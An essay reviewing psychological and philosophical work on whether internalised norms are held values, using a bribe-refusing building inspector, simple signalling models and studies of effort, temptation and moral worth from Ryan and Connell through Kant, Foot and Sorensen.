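Ryan and Connell (1989) measured these differences in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization* by asking children why they did things. They began with schoolwork, having 355 children in grades 3 to 6 at a suburban school rate 34 reasons on a four-point scale from "not at all true" to "very true". The reasons for doing homework could be external (such as that the teacher would yell), introjected (that the child would be ashamed) or identified (that the child wanted to learn). Ryan and Connell added intrinsic reasons, such as fun, but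 did not measure integrated regulation.

If the reasons form a scale, neighbouring ones should correlate more strongly than distant ones, and for homework they did. Fear of yelling correlated at .30 with shame, at .12 with wanting to learn, and at −.16 with fun. Ryan and Connell had dropped eight reasons from the survey because the answers varied too little or didn't fit the expected pattern, so a good fit in that school would be weak evidence for a scale. But the pattern reappeared in three new samples totalling 718 children.

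They then asked about moral conduct. Younger children explained why they would keep a promise to a friend, be nice to others, not hit someone when angry, and not make fun of a child who made a mistake. Teenagers answered some of the same questions and others about lying, stealing and helping someone in distress. Intrinsic reasons did not apply here, since hardly anyone refrains from hitting because refraining is enjoyable. In four samples totalling 972 pupils, introjected and identified reasons correlated at .48 to .69, while external and identified reasons correlated at only .08 to .24.

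Children who say they keep promises because they would feel bad otherwise usually also say that keeping promises is important. This suggests that guilt and endorsement tend to occur together, and that it may often be a mistake to ask which one is a child's "real" reason.

Ryan and Connell also looked for outside measures that would distinguish identified reasons from introjected ones. Empathy did not, correlating at .34 with identified reasons and .31 with introjected ones among 268 urban schoolchildren. A test of principled moral reasoning did slightly better among 214 high-school students, correlating at .20 with identified reasons and −.03 with introjected ones. But a correlation of .20 means that either score accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other.

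Ratings by adults who knew the children showed little difference either. Mothers' ratings of how motivated their children were at school correlated at .16 with introjected reasons and .17 with identified ones. The correlations were .19 and .26 for fathers, and .07 and .14 for teachers. These adults weren't asked to tell guilt from endorsement, so they might have been able to. But a child who works from guilt evidently looks about as motivated as one who thinks the work matters. The two kinds of reasons did differ in their link to anxiety. Children who gave introjected reasons reported the most worry and self-blame after failing.

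All these results rely on children's self-reports, and Ryan and Connell warn that the reasons people endorse may differ from their actual motives. They think reports of introjection are especially likely to be distorted. In every sample that answered the final version of the moral survey, identified reasons got the highest ratings, averaging above 3.3 out of 4. Some children may have known which answer sounded best.

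The categories also don't cleanly separate people who conform because of how others will react from people who have absorbed the norm. "I want people to like me" and "I'd feel ashamed of myself" both count as introjected, so an inspector who fears gossip and one who fears her own conscience could get the same score. "Because that's the rule" counts as external, although an inspector who has absorbed the rule may say that even when nobody is enforcing it.

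According to Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, the social setting influences which form internalisation takes, and so whether a norm gets past the guilt stage. Ryan and Connell's results are compatible with this. Pupils who felt good in their mothers' company were more likely to give identified reasons, with correlations of .27 in a junior high school and .21 in a high school. But the influence could run the other way, since children who already share their parents' values may get on better with them.

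### Norms as ends in themselves

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people have an inborn psychology for norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) summarises their model as two linked mechanisms. The first detects signs of a local norm, works out what the norm requires, and passes the result to the second. The second stores the rule and generates motives to follow it and to punish people who break it. Sripada and Stich hold that "people are motivated to comply with norms as ultimate ends", and not just as a means to something else.

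Children enforce social norms from an early age, which is some of the evidence that people internalize them. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish an unfair division between two other people. Adults also tip in restaurants they will never visit again.

To explain why natural selection would favour such motives, the economist Herbert Gintis argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003) that most norms benefit the people who follow them, so a general capacity to internalise norms could spread. Groups could then also use that capacity to instil norms that disadvantaged the individual but benefited everyone else. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich (2011) similarly propose that life in groups with shared standards selected for minds adapted to learning, following and enforcing them.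 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in this tradition also think that people have a conformity bias, which leads them to adopt what most of their community does.

When Sripada and Stich say that people follow an internalised norm as an "ultimate end", they mean that complying with the norm is itself the end. This differs from thinking that something matters in itself, so a person can internalise a norm without holding it as a value. Their account covers rules about clothes as well as rules about killing, and somebody may wear the correct hat as an ultimate end without thinking that anything depends on hats. By contrast, the inspector who cares about the staircase wants nobody to fall. A mechanism that stores whatever rule is current would have given her the opposite rule in a corrupt office, and she would have followed that as an ultimate end too.

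Heyes disputes that humans inherit any mechanism specifically for norms. On her account, people inherit general learning processes that have many other uses and that other species share. Children then build a set of explicit, specifically normative skills through social interaction, using reasoning and their ability to think about other minds. She calls such a culturally inherited skill a "cognitive gadget". She presents this as a framework for testing her theory against the theory that humans inherit a mechanism for norms, and doesn't claim to have shown that hers is right.

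If general learning is enough to explain how people take in norms, an inspector may keep refusing bribes when she is alone because refusing has gone well for her hundreds of times. She would then be acting from habit, and need not value compliance as an end. Heyes's account also gives a larger role to the adults who talk to children about rules. A child who hears what a rule is for has something to care about besides the rule, but Freedman's boys were given no such explanation.

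### Is an internalised norm a held value?

Some people would say it is misguided to look for a further step. They argue that every value has a social origin, so if a social origin disqualified a commitment, nobody would hold any values. In their view, once a norm guides someone without outside enforcement, it is as much her own as a value can be. Gintis comes close to this view when he treats an internalised norm as something people value for its own sake.

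The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People also get their accents from those around them and keep them in private, but an accent isn't a commitment to anything.

Suppose the inspector's father, a docker, taught her never to inform on a workmate. She discovers that a colleague has been taking bribes to approve unsafe staircases, and the city has an anonymous line for reporting this. She has thought about her father's rule and decided that in this case it protects a crook and endangers the tenants. She would like to be rid of it. But whenever she picks up the phone, she feels like a traitor and puts it down.

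She follows her father's rule without any enforcement, so she has internalised it. If internalised norms are held values, she values never informing. A defender of that view can say that people often hold conflicting values, and that she feels the conflict as guilt. This would be convincing if she still saw something good in keeping quiet, such as loyalty to a man who had once helped her, but she sees nothing good in it. In the terms of self-determination theory, the rule is introjected. The Stanford Encyclopedia also allows that the processes behind norm-following may be partly automatic and insensitive to a person's explicit judgements, in which case they could make her act against her own view.

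The obvious alternative is to require that she endorse the norm on reflection, which she doesn't. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman looks at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it, provided she can reflect on it rationally and without deceiving herself. If her father enforced his rule by refusing to speak to her for days, she might well have resisted, and her desire to follow it would then not count as autonomous, as we would expect. But perhaps he explained it kindly, at a time when foremen sacked men on a rumour. She might see nothing to object to in that upbringing and still reject the rule today, so an acceptable history doesn't make it a value she now holds.

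Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) has the best-known argument that autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values. In its main example, Ann is a philosopher who has become exceptionally hard-working through her own choices. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, until her dean has her brainwashed overnight into having values like Ann's. Beth now endorses her new values as fully as Ann does, yet Mele denies that she is autonomous in the way Ann is, so on his view endorsement isn't enough for autonomy.

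Mele is persuasive about autonomy, but Beth's case is evidence against using a person's history to decide whether they hold a value. The new Beth cares about philosophy and would go on caring if the dean and all her colleagues lost interest, so she isn't conforming to anyone's expectations. The dean may have wronged her, and she may deserve no credit for her hard work, but neither would show that she doesn't value the work.

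Reflection can also be less reliable than the feeling it rejects. Suppose a different inspector has read a clever defence of bribery as a way of getting round slow officials. She now calls her scruples a superstition, but she still feels guilty at the thought of passing a bad staircase for money and refuses to do it. If holding a value required endorsing it on reflection, she wouldn't hold this one. Yet her guilt may express a concern for the tenants that her new theory leaves out. Huckleberry Finn is in a similar position.

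Both inspectors reject a norm but follow it out of guilt, so neither the guilt nor the rejection can tell us which of them holds a value. We have to ask what the guilt is about. If the staircase were in an empty building due for demolition the next morning, someone who feared for the tenants should feel much less troubled about passing it, while someone who felt bound only by a rule would feel just as bad. Someone who feared for the tenants might still object that the permit was going to whoever paid, but that is a concern about fairness, which is also more than a rule. The docker's daughter can likewise imagine that her silence would do her colleague no good, say because he had already resigned and left the country. If reporting his staircases would still feel like treachery, her guilt has little to do with him.

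## Effort and cost as signs

Only the inspector can know what her guilt is about, but an observer can often find out what she gave up. She may have refused a contractor's offer of a month's wages to pass a staircase, spent unpaid evenings checking the joists, or made an enemy of someone who can hurt her career. Effort here means whatever a person gives up or puts in to do right, including money, time, risk and the work of finding out what is right.

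Making a personal sacrifice to do right is different from struggling with oneself to do it. Kelly Sorensen's model of effort and moral worth addresses the struggle. *When it's not easy to do the right thing* describes studies of 192 children under ten and 193 adults. Children came to admire people who made a personal sacrifice to do right before they came to admire people who overcame an inner conflict.

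### When a cost separates the two

Suppose that refusing a bribe costs the inspector c, the amount of the bribe, and that being thought honest is worth B to her whatever her motives. A safe staircase and an honest permit are worth a further v to her if she holds the value, but nothing if she merely conforms.

A holder refuses when v + B is more than c, or equivalently when c − v is less than B. A conformer refuses only when B alone is more than c. The refusal therefore separates them when

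c − v < B < c.

Let c be 100, v be 60 and B be 50. Refusing is worth 110 to the holder, so she gives up the 100. It is worth only 50 to the conformer, so she takes the bribe. Now suppose the city starts auditing permits, and anyone who takes a bribe can expect to lose 70. Refusing is then worth 180 to the holder and 120 to the conformer. Both refuse, so giving up the 100 no longer distinguishes the holder from the conformer.

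| Situation | Bribe given up | Worth of refusing to a holder | Worth of refusing to a conformer | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 110 | 50 | Holder only |
| Audit | 100 | 180 | 120 | Both |
| No audit, small bribe | 40 | 110 | 50 | Both |
| No audit, large bribe | 150 | 110 | 50 | Neither |
| Audit, large bribe | 150 | 180 | 120 | Holder only |

We can't infer much from the size of a sacrifice until we know what else the person gained by making it. Without the audit, any bribe between 50 and 110 distinguishes the two inspectors, but with it the bribe has to be between 120 and 180, because the audit gives both of them another reason to refuse. An inspector who accepts 150 when nobody is auditing may still hold the value, just not strongly enough to refuse that much money.

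In practice nobody knows v, but the same reasoning gives a minimum for it. Anyone who refuses 100 without an audit must value honest inspection at 50 or more, since her reputation accounts for the other 50. With the audit the minimum is −20, so even someone who slightly preferred dishonest inspections would refuse. Also, c is the cost to the inspector herself, and a month's wages is a smaller loss to her if she has a rich husband.

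The example treats B as fixed, but her colleagues will think well of her for refusing only if they take the refusal as a sign of commitment, and they have less reason to do so if everyone refuses. Suppose her reputation is worth 50 if they are certain she is committed, 25 if they think it as likely as not, and nothing if she takes the bribe. Under the audit, a conformer needs another 30 to make refusing worthwhile, so her colleagues must think it at least 60% likely that someone who refuses is committed. If at least 60% of inspectors hold the value, everyone refuses. If only half do, some conformers will take the bribe. In equilibrium, two-thirds of the conformers refuse, and a refusal raises the probability that an inspector holds the value from 50% to 60%. Before the audit, a refusal would have made the observer certain that the inspector held it.

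### Three motives in one act

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, give a general model of this problem. People in the model do good partly because they care about it, partly for material rewards, and partly for their image. They contribute until the cost of doing a little more equals the combined strength of the three motives. An observer who knows that cost can therefore work out the total, but not each motive's share.

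Material rewards make this harder because they attract people who want money. In the simplest version of the model, how much people want money is unrelated to how much they care about the cause, and everyone cares equally about their image. The weight that observers give to a person's effort as evidence that she cares is then

1 / (1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²),

where y is the rate of pay, σ_y is how widely people vary in their desire for money, and σ_a is how widely they vary in caring about the cause. If these two spreads are equal, the weight is 1 without pay, one half when y is 1, and one fifth when y is 2.

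A reward that spoils the image of a good act can make people do less of it. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without pay, 52% of the women agreed, but only 30% did when the programme paid about seven dollars. When they could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% agreed. For men, the corresponding rates were 28%, 37% and 33%. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more about appearing compassionate. Under their model, that difference would produce this pattern, but they assume the difference and don't measure it.

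Publicity has a similar drawback. When people differ in how much they care about their image, observers suspect that anyone who does good in public is showing off. In the model, when visibility is already high, making good deeds eight times as visible only doubles what people contribute for the sake of their image.

A person may also be her own audience. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they may do good now to think well of themselves later. Bénabou and Tirole show that the same equations cover this case, so B doesn't necessarily fall to zero when the inspector is alone.

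In Slate Star Codex's *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards*, the writer recalls believing that he ought to give more to charity. Any amount seemed to leave him a bad person for not giving more, so he kept giving little. Then he met people who had agreed that giving 10% of their income was enough to be proud of, and he immediately pledged 10%. He compares this to society selling moral respectability in return for effort. His pledge doesn't show that he was merely conforming, since v alone may have been too small to cover the cost, while v and B together were enough.

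### Effort with and without an audience

Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier published a test of these ideas in 2009. They asked 161 Princeton students to press two keys alternately for up to five minutes. Each pair of presses earned money for a charity, starting at one cent and falling to a hundredth of a cent after 1,200 pairs. Some students could also earn as much for themselves as they raised. Some worked anonymously, while others had to tell the rest of the room afterwards which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised and whether they had earned anything themselves.

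The average numbers of pairs, for charities that students thought their fellow students approved of, were:

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No pay | 548 | 822 |
| Pay | 740 | 702 |

Without pay, students pressed 50% more pairs when they had an audience. Pay raised effort in private but not in public, where the average fell from 822 to 702 pairs, a drop that could easily be chance. Others who pressed for large personal bonuses averaged 1,290 pairs, so the students in public hadn't reached their physical limit. For charities they thought other students disliked, unpaid students averaged only 200 to 300 pairs, with or without an audience, so the students in public weren't just showing off their speed.

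This is strong evidence that image motivates effort, because the students were randomly assigned to work in public or alone, and with or without pay. But it shows only an average effect, so if one student pressed 822 pairs in front of the others, we can't tell whether she would have done as much alone.

The 548 pairs also don't reliably measure how much students cared. Unpaid students working in private still pressed about 204 pairs for charities they thought others disliked. Ariely, Bracha and Meier suggest that some felt obliged to do a minimum because they had agreed to take part. This obligation presumably produced some of the 548 pairs too, and the wish to think well of oneself may also have contributed.

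### Credibility-enhancing displays

An act can also be a greater burden for someone insincere than for someone sincere. Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people who learn from others look for "credibility-enhancing displays", which are acts that would burden or harm someone who didn't believe what she professed. If a stranger tells you that a blue mushroom is safe to eat, you have better evidence that he believes it once he eats several himself. Henrich thinks learners came to look for such displays because people can easily mislead with words. He also uses the idea to explain how demanding religious practices help beliefs spread.

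In the bribery example, both inspectors lose 100, but only the holder gets something she values in return. With the mushrooms, the sincere person expects no loss, while the liar expects to get ill. That makes the display hard to fake, but it is evidence only of belief. Similarly, an inspector who climbs a ladder to avoid a rotten staircase shows that she thinks it will collapse, whether or not she cares about the tenants. Using her own money to have a carpenter prop up the staircase would be better evidence that she cares, because someone indifferent to the tenants would consider the money wasted.

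Social pressure can also make these displays unreliable signs of held values. Someone who fasts in a village that shuns those who don't may be avoiding a penalty, like the conformer under the audit.

### What observers infer from effort

People treat effort as a sign of good character. Bigman and Tamir (2016), in *The road to heaven is paved with effort*, propose that we take effort to show how important a goal is to someone. Across seven studies, they found that people thought better of someone they saw as working harder at a good act, and worse of someone they saw as working harder at a bad one. In the third study, this effect didn't depend on the outcome.

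*The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports from eight studies with 5,502 participants that people treat displays of effort as signs of moral character. The studies covered paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. In the basic design, which Celniker describes in *The Valorization of Effort*, participants read short descriptions of two workers, one of whom tried harder, and rated both. They considered the harder worker more moral even when the extra effort produced nothing more. This remained true after Celniker controlled for how warm, competent and productive each worker seemed. *Is it Worth the Hustle?* reports that the effect also appeared in Germany and Mexico.

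These experiments measure what observers think. The workers were invented, so they had no real motives for the observers to get right or wrong. To find out whether observers are right, researchers would need to compare people's visible effort with an independent measure of what they value.

Observers' admiration can also make effort a less reliable sign. If colleagues admire the inspector for staying late even when she accomplishes nothing, staying late becomes worth more to someone who only wants admiration. In the numerical example, if B rises from 50 to 110, conformers will also accept a cost of 100. The size of B also depends on the kind of act. Anderson et al. (2024) argue in *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* that people save their praise for acts that go beyond expectations. Refusing a bribe in an honest office therefore earns little praise, although accepting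 one may bring a heavy penalty.

Johnson and Park (2019), in *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, found that people praise gifts of time more than comparable gifts of money because they think volunteers are more emotionally invested, even though they believe, correctly according to Johnson and Park, that giving time typically does less good. This suggests looking at what someone does when she has to choose between being useful and being admired. A well-paid lawyer who wants the local shelter to have more beds may do better to work an extra day and send it the money, though she would be admired more for spending the day there making beds. Sending the money is some evidence that she cares about the shelter, but making beds is weaker evidence that she doesn't, since she may simply enjoy the company.

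### Enforcing a norm without believing in it

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argue in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people who conform because of social pressure sometimes punish dissenters to make their own conformity look sincere. Enforcing a norm may therefore not show more commitment to it than following it does.

They first tested this on 52 students at a supposed wine tasting. Each student tasted three samples from the same bottle, one with vinegar added. Before rating them, the student saw the ratings of four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer. All four rated one of the two identical samples far above the other. A fifth simulated taster then rated the two the same.

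About half the students went along with the majority and rated the second wine below the first. Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability. The students who had conformed graded the dissenter below the majority when the grades were public, but above the majority when they were private. Some of these students may have tasted a difference, but that wouldn't explain why the public and private grades differed.

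In a second experiment, 76 students read part of a deliberately nonsensical essay by the physicist Alan Sokal, which they believed was by a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. Again, students who had praised the essay graded a dissenter below the majority in public, but they graded the two about equally in private.

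A third study found that this strategy works, because observers took enforcement as a sign that the enforcer genuinely supported the norm. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan note in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that this implies an enforcer will seem more sincere than a bystander who does nothing.

However, giving a dissenter a bad grade required very little effort and no money from the students. In terms of the inequality, c was below B, so conformers had reason to do it too. The experiments therefore show that observers can give people credit for a display that requires almost no effort or money, but they do not show that conformers will make large sacrifices to enforce norms they doubt.

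Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, had participants play a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. After each round, participants could spend some of their own money to punish their partner. They punished cheating more often when the choices were labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" than when they were labelled "A" and "B". The increase included what Mieth and colleagues call hypocritical punishment, in which the punisher had cheated too.

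People will pay to enforce a standard that they have just broken. This doesn't show whether they hold it, because they may value honesty weakly or may just be angry about losing money. Comparing how much someone spends on punishing others with how much she spends on helping them would be a better check. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* measured helping by offering participants credits for squeezing a handle, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. It found that hypocritical blame went with less motivation to help others.

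### The work of finding out what is right

Suppose the inspector has always passed balcony railings of a certain height, as her office does. One evening she reads accident reports at home to find out whether children fall over railings of that height. None of her colleagues will ever know, so B is close to zero. The holder will make any effort below 60, while the conformer has no reason to make any.

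Unseen inquiry can therefore be evidence of held values at a lower cost than visible good deeds. With B at 50, a visible act distinguishes the two inspectors only if it costs more than 50, so small visible kindnesses are almost no evidence. But if an inspector spends even an hour reading when it earns her no approval, that is some evidence that she cares.

The disadvantage is that many people who do care won't make the effort. In the example, a holder would bear costs of up to 110 with approval, but only up to 60 without it. Thinking may be especially easy to neglect. *Cognitive effort for self, strangers, and charities* reports two studies in which participants chose demanding mental work less often when the reward went to their preferred charity than when it went to themselves. So the inspector may still care about children even if she never reads the accident reports.

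Refusing information that takes almost no effort to get is a worse sign than failing to look for information that takes time to find. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Jason Dana, Jason Kuang and Roberto Weber, who let people remain ignorant of how their choices affected others. Many apparent altruists chose not to know and then acted selfishly. An inspector who mainly wants to think well of herself has a similar reason to leave accident reports unopened. If she changes the subject when a colleague offers to summarize them in one sentence, she can't blame a lack of time.

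The inspector may inquire for reasons other than moral concern. She may be curious, enjoy winning arguments, or want an excuse to carry on as before, in which case she will stop reading at the first reassuring report. People in some circles, such as philosophy departments, admire moral inquiry, so B isn't close to zero there. And if observers began to treat reading accident reports as proof of good character, ambitious inspectors would make sure others saw them doing it.

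Moral inquiry is therefore a better sign than an equally demanding visible good deed, provided the person didn't expect anyone to learn of the inquiry. It becomes much more convincing if she keeps going after finding a convenient answer, or acts on an inconvenient one. Suppose the reports persuade the inspector that the railings are too low. If she starts failing railings that she has passed for years, she will have to face angry builders and admit that she was wrong about the earlier ones. Curiosity would explain why she read the reports, but not why she started failing the railings.

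## Inner struggle and ease as signs

Two inspectors have started rejecting railings that they used to pass. One does it without hesitation. The other does it too, but she lies awake dreading the builders' anger and half wishes she had never opened the accident reports. Some people would say the second inspector has shown more commitment, because she had more to overcome. Others would say that if she really cared about children falling, she wouldn't find it so hard.

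### Aristotle's ranking

Aristotle would have preferred the first inspector. He distinguished virtue from continence, which is doing what one knows is right despite wanting to do something else. According to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a virtuous person's appetite and reason "speak with the same voice", and she takes pleasure in acting well. Aristotle considered continence praiseworthy but ranked it below virtue, because he thought wanting the wrong thing was a fault even in someone who never acted on it.

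Schroeder (2016) points out in *The Harmony Thesis and the Problem of Continence in Contemporary Virtue Ethics* that Aristotle considered only bodily pleasures when he contrasted people who act well with ease and people who act well despite inner struggle. His contrast would not cover an inspector tempted by money, but recent philosophers have extended it to honesty, charity and courage.

One objection is that the virtuous person seems to get credit for something she finds easy. Aristotle answers that becoming virtuous is the hard part, since people become honest by repeatedly doing honest things until they like it. Geoffrey Scarre accepts much of this in *The continence of virtue*, but thinks that the work never ends, so virtue is a mature form of continence. He describes two men, Jim and Jack, who each promised to drive their mother to visit a friend in hospital but would rather stay in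 bed. Both get up, and Jim is content to have done the right thing, while Jack also wants to become someone who does such things gladly.

If Scarre is right, a struggle means different things at different stages. A new inspector who has to force herself to send back a hamper may be learning to care. If sending one back is still as hard after twenty years, she has probably been restraining herself all that time, like Jim. But an observer who saw only Jim and Jack leaving the house could not tell them apart.

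### Kant's grieving philanthropist

Kant seems to rank the two inspectors the other way. In the *Groundwork*, he imagines a man who has always helped people because he sympathises with them. Kant finds this amiable but denies that it has true moral worth. Then the man is so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. He forces himself to help anyway, solely because it is his duty. Kant says that this is the first time his action has genuine moral worth.

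H. J. Paton argued in *The Categorical Imperative* (1947) that Kant was isolating one motive so that we can see it, and rejected the common reading that Kant thinks less of people who enjoy helping. While the man has both sympathy and a sense of duty, his help could come from either. Grief removes the sympathy, much as Kelman removed the supports for an opinion, and if the man still helps, his sense of duty must be enough. This doesn't imply that he is better off without sympathy. Barbara Herman (1981) adds that Kant's remark concerns this particular man, who used to help from sympathy, so it doesn't follow that everyone who feels sympathy is acting from it.

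Richard Henson (1979) compared two ways of understanding moral worth to two military documents. A battle citation honours a soldier for winning against the odds, so it requires a fight. A fitness report certifies that he is ready to fight, whether or not he has faced an enemy. If moral worth is like a fitness report, the philanthropist could have had it before his grief, provided his sense of duty would already have been enough to make him help. To find out whether someone holds a value, we need to know whether it would be enough to make them act on it, and sometimes we can only learn this by seeing them struggle.

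Kant elsewhere describes virtue as a "moral disposition in struggle". But Vujošević (2020), in *Kant's Conception of Moral Strength*, argues that for Kant, even a man who feels like helping has to control himself, so that he doesn't help simply because he feels like it. This struggle involves no temptation to do wrong, and an onlooker would see only a man cheerfully helping.

Kant also thought that experience could never show with certainty that anyone had acted purely from duty, because a hidden impulse of self-love might always have been the real cause. People like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have, so they can't settle the matter by looking inward either.

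This doubt applies to the philanthropist too, if we imagine him as a real man. His grief rules out sympathy as his motive, but isolating one motive requires ruling out all the others. He might still be helping because neighbours have come to rely on him and expect it, or because he wants to go on thinking of himself as generous.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Philippa Foot tried to account for both intuitions in *Virtues and Vices* (1978). When a man finds it hard not to steal, Foot thinks we have to ask why. Poverty makes theft more tempting, so a poor man needs more honesty than a rich one to leave a purse alone. His difficulty comes from his circumstances, and overcoming it shows great virtue. But if a man has plenty of money and is still tempted to take the purse, the difficulty comes from his character and shows that he isn't fully honest. Schroeder adds that a rich man who finds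 it easy not to steal is truly honest only if he would still not be tempted after losing his money.

Foot applied this distinction to Kant's philanthropist. In her view, charity includes sympathy, so a person who helps easily generally shows more charity than one who helps from duty alone. But grief would make helping hard for anybody, so the philanthropist who helps while grieving shows great virtue. Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament and helps from duty. On Foot's account, this man's difficulty counts against his charity, although he behaves the same way as the grieving man.

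An observer therefore needs to know what the inspector's life is like. Her hesitation over a bribe is no evidence that she doesn't care about the staircase if she can't pay for her child's medicine, but it is some evidence if she is comfortably off and wants a better car. Circumstances and character aren't always this easy to separate, because poverty tempts only people who want what money buys. The deciding factor seems to be whether a good person in her position would have the same desire.

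In papers of 1978 and 1979, John McDowell made a stronger claim about what ease involves. He argued that the way a virtuous person sees a situation silences the attractions of acting wrongly, so that in that situation they aren't reasons for her at all, even outweighed ones. On this view, a virtuous inspector may know that the money would pay for a holiday, but once she has seen the rotten joists, that fact no longer counts in favour of passing the staircase. A continent inspector still weighs the holiday as a reason to pass it, and decides not to.

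Silencing is an imperfect sign of a held value because people who have only absorbed a rule can experience it too. In an office where nobody has taken a bribe for decades, such an inspector may refuse one as automatically as she stops at a red light, without considering the money or whether the joists are sound.

An observer can learn little from the inspector's struggle or ease, as some invented percentages illustrate. Suppose 30% of people who hold the value struggle over a certain bribe, as do 60% of those who fear disapproval and 20% of those who follow an absorbed rule. If conformers are split evenly between the last two groups, 40% of them struggle. An observer who starts with a 50% probability that the inspector holds the value would lower it to 43% after seeing her struggle, or raise it to 54% after seeing her refuse easily. Ease would be better evidence if all the conformers were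 fearful, raising the probability to 64%.

In other cases, a lack of conflict would be a bad sign. Karen Stohr's *Moral Cacophony* (2003) describes a company owner who has to dismiss several employees to save the firm. An owner who cares about her employees will find this painful, and one who dismisses them easily seems to be missing something. So Stohr denies that acting with ease is always better.

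Defenders of Aristotle have two replies. Schroeder says the owner who feels nothing has the vice of hardness, which is feeling less pain than one should, so her ease isn't virtue. Scarre says the harmony in question is mainly between a person's motives, and needn't make her calm. The good owner can grieve over the dismissals without being at all inclined to avoid them.

These replies depend on the difference between being pained by the harm a right act causes and being tempted to do wrong. An observer can easily miss this difference. Suppose the inspector has to condemn a building in January, forcing the tenants to leave, and she sits in her car for ten minutes before going in. She may be thinking about the tenants or about the landlord's bribe. If she is thinking about the tenants, we would expect her to spend the afternoon calling the housing office, which the bribe would give her no reason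 to do.

### Effort required and effort expended

Kelly Sorensen (2010) proposed a model to explain why both ease and struggle can seem admirable. In *The Relationship Between Effort and Moral Worth*, Douglas (2013) describes the model and suggests three changes to it.

In Sorensen's main example, three people each give $100 to UNICEF to help disadvantaged children. Janette has no contrary desire and gives effortlessly. Lori would like to spend the money on herself and has to make a considerable effort to write the cheque. Nigel has something like a phobia of donating and gives only after an extreme struggle. Sorensen's intuition is that Janette and Nigel both deserve more credit than Lori.

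He explains this with two quantities. Effort expended is the effort someone actually makes, and it adds to her credit. Effort required is the effort she needs to make in order to do the right thing at all, and it reduces her credit. Both effects are steeper at the extremes, which produces a U-shaped curve. For example, let effort expended (e) and effort required (r) each run from 0 to 10, and let credit equal

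e²/10 + (10 − r)²/10.

This formula and its numbers are invented, but they have the shape Sorensen describes. The last two rows of the table are cases Douglas uses against him.

| Donor | Effort required | Effort expended | Credit on Sorensen's model | Credit after Douglas's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janette, who gives with ease | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lori, who would like to keep the money | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
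| Nigel, who has a phobia of giving | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Janette, if she runs a marathon to give the same $100 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A willing donor whom the law obstructs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the marathon case, Janette enters a race whose $100 entry fee goes to UNICEF if she finishes, although she knows that posting a cheque would do just as much good. Sorensen's model would give her more credit than anyone else. Douglas thinks this is implausible and counts only effort that makes the act better, or that the agent reasonably believes will do so. The willing donor has to work hard because her society discourages charity with complicated regulations. This obstacle is outside her character, so Douglas, in agreement with Foot, doesn't let it reduce her credit.

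Douglas also adds what he calls the effort limit, the most effort a person would have made if she had needed to. One version of Janette would have given her $100 even against strong contrary desires. Another gave it but would have kept it at the first sign of difficulty, so she did the right thing partly by luck.

Treating struggle as evidence is partly right, because struggle shows that a motive has at least a certain strength. Someone who makes an effort of 10 must have an effort limit of at least 10. If she gives with ease, her limit could be anything, and we can't find out what it is until giving becomes hard for her.

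Inner struggle doesn't reveal a person's motive. Douglas reads Sorensen's model as covering only acts that already meet the other conditions for credit, such as having the right motive. In Sorensen's example, Nigel struggles violently over giving, but we know he wants to help children only because Sorensen stipulates it. If Nigel had given because a colleague was collecting at his desk, an equally violent struggle would show how much he dreaded looking stingy.

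### How observers judge conflict

Ordinary people disagree about inner conflict as much as philosophers do, and their judgments seem to change with age. *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, 2016) reports four studies. In the first, 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults heard about two children who both kept a promise to tidy up, though one of them was tempted to break it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, 78% of the children gave a prize to the untempted child, while 69% of the adults gave it to the tempted one. In the later studies, children up to age eight also thought the untempted character was better.

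Children may simply have trouble understanding that someone can want two things at once. *She Helped Even Though She Wanted to Play* describes two studies in which the stories mentioned a difficulty but didn't spell out two conflicting desires. Most eight- and nine-year-olds, and some six- and seven-year-olds, then thought well of a character who overcame the difficulty to act morally, as adults do.

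Adults don't always admire the tempted person either. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025) discusses an experiment by McManus and colleagues in which adults preferred someone who returned a lost wallet without wanting the cash to someone who returned it after a struggle. This result may differ from Starmans and Bloom's because the studies used different stories. Starmans and Bloom's untempted child didn't like playing outside, so she gave up nothing by staying in to tidy, and doing so showed little commitment.

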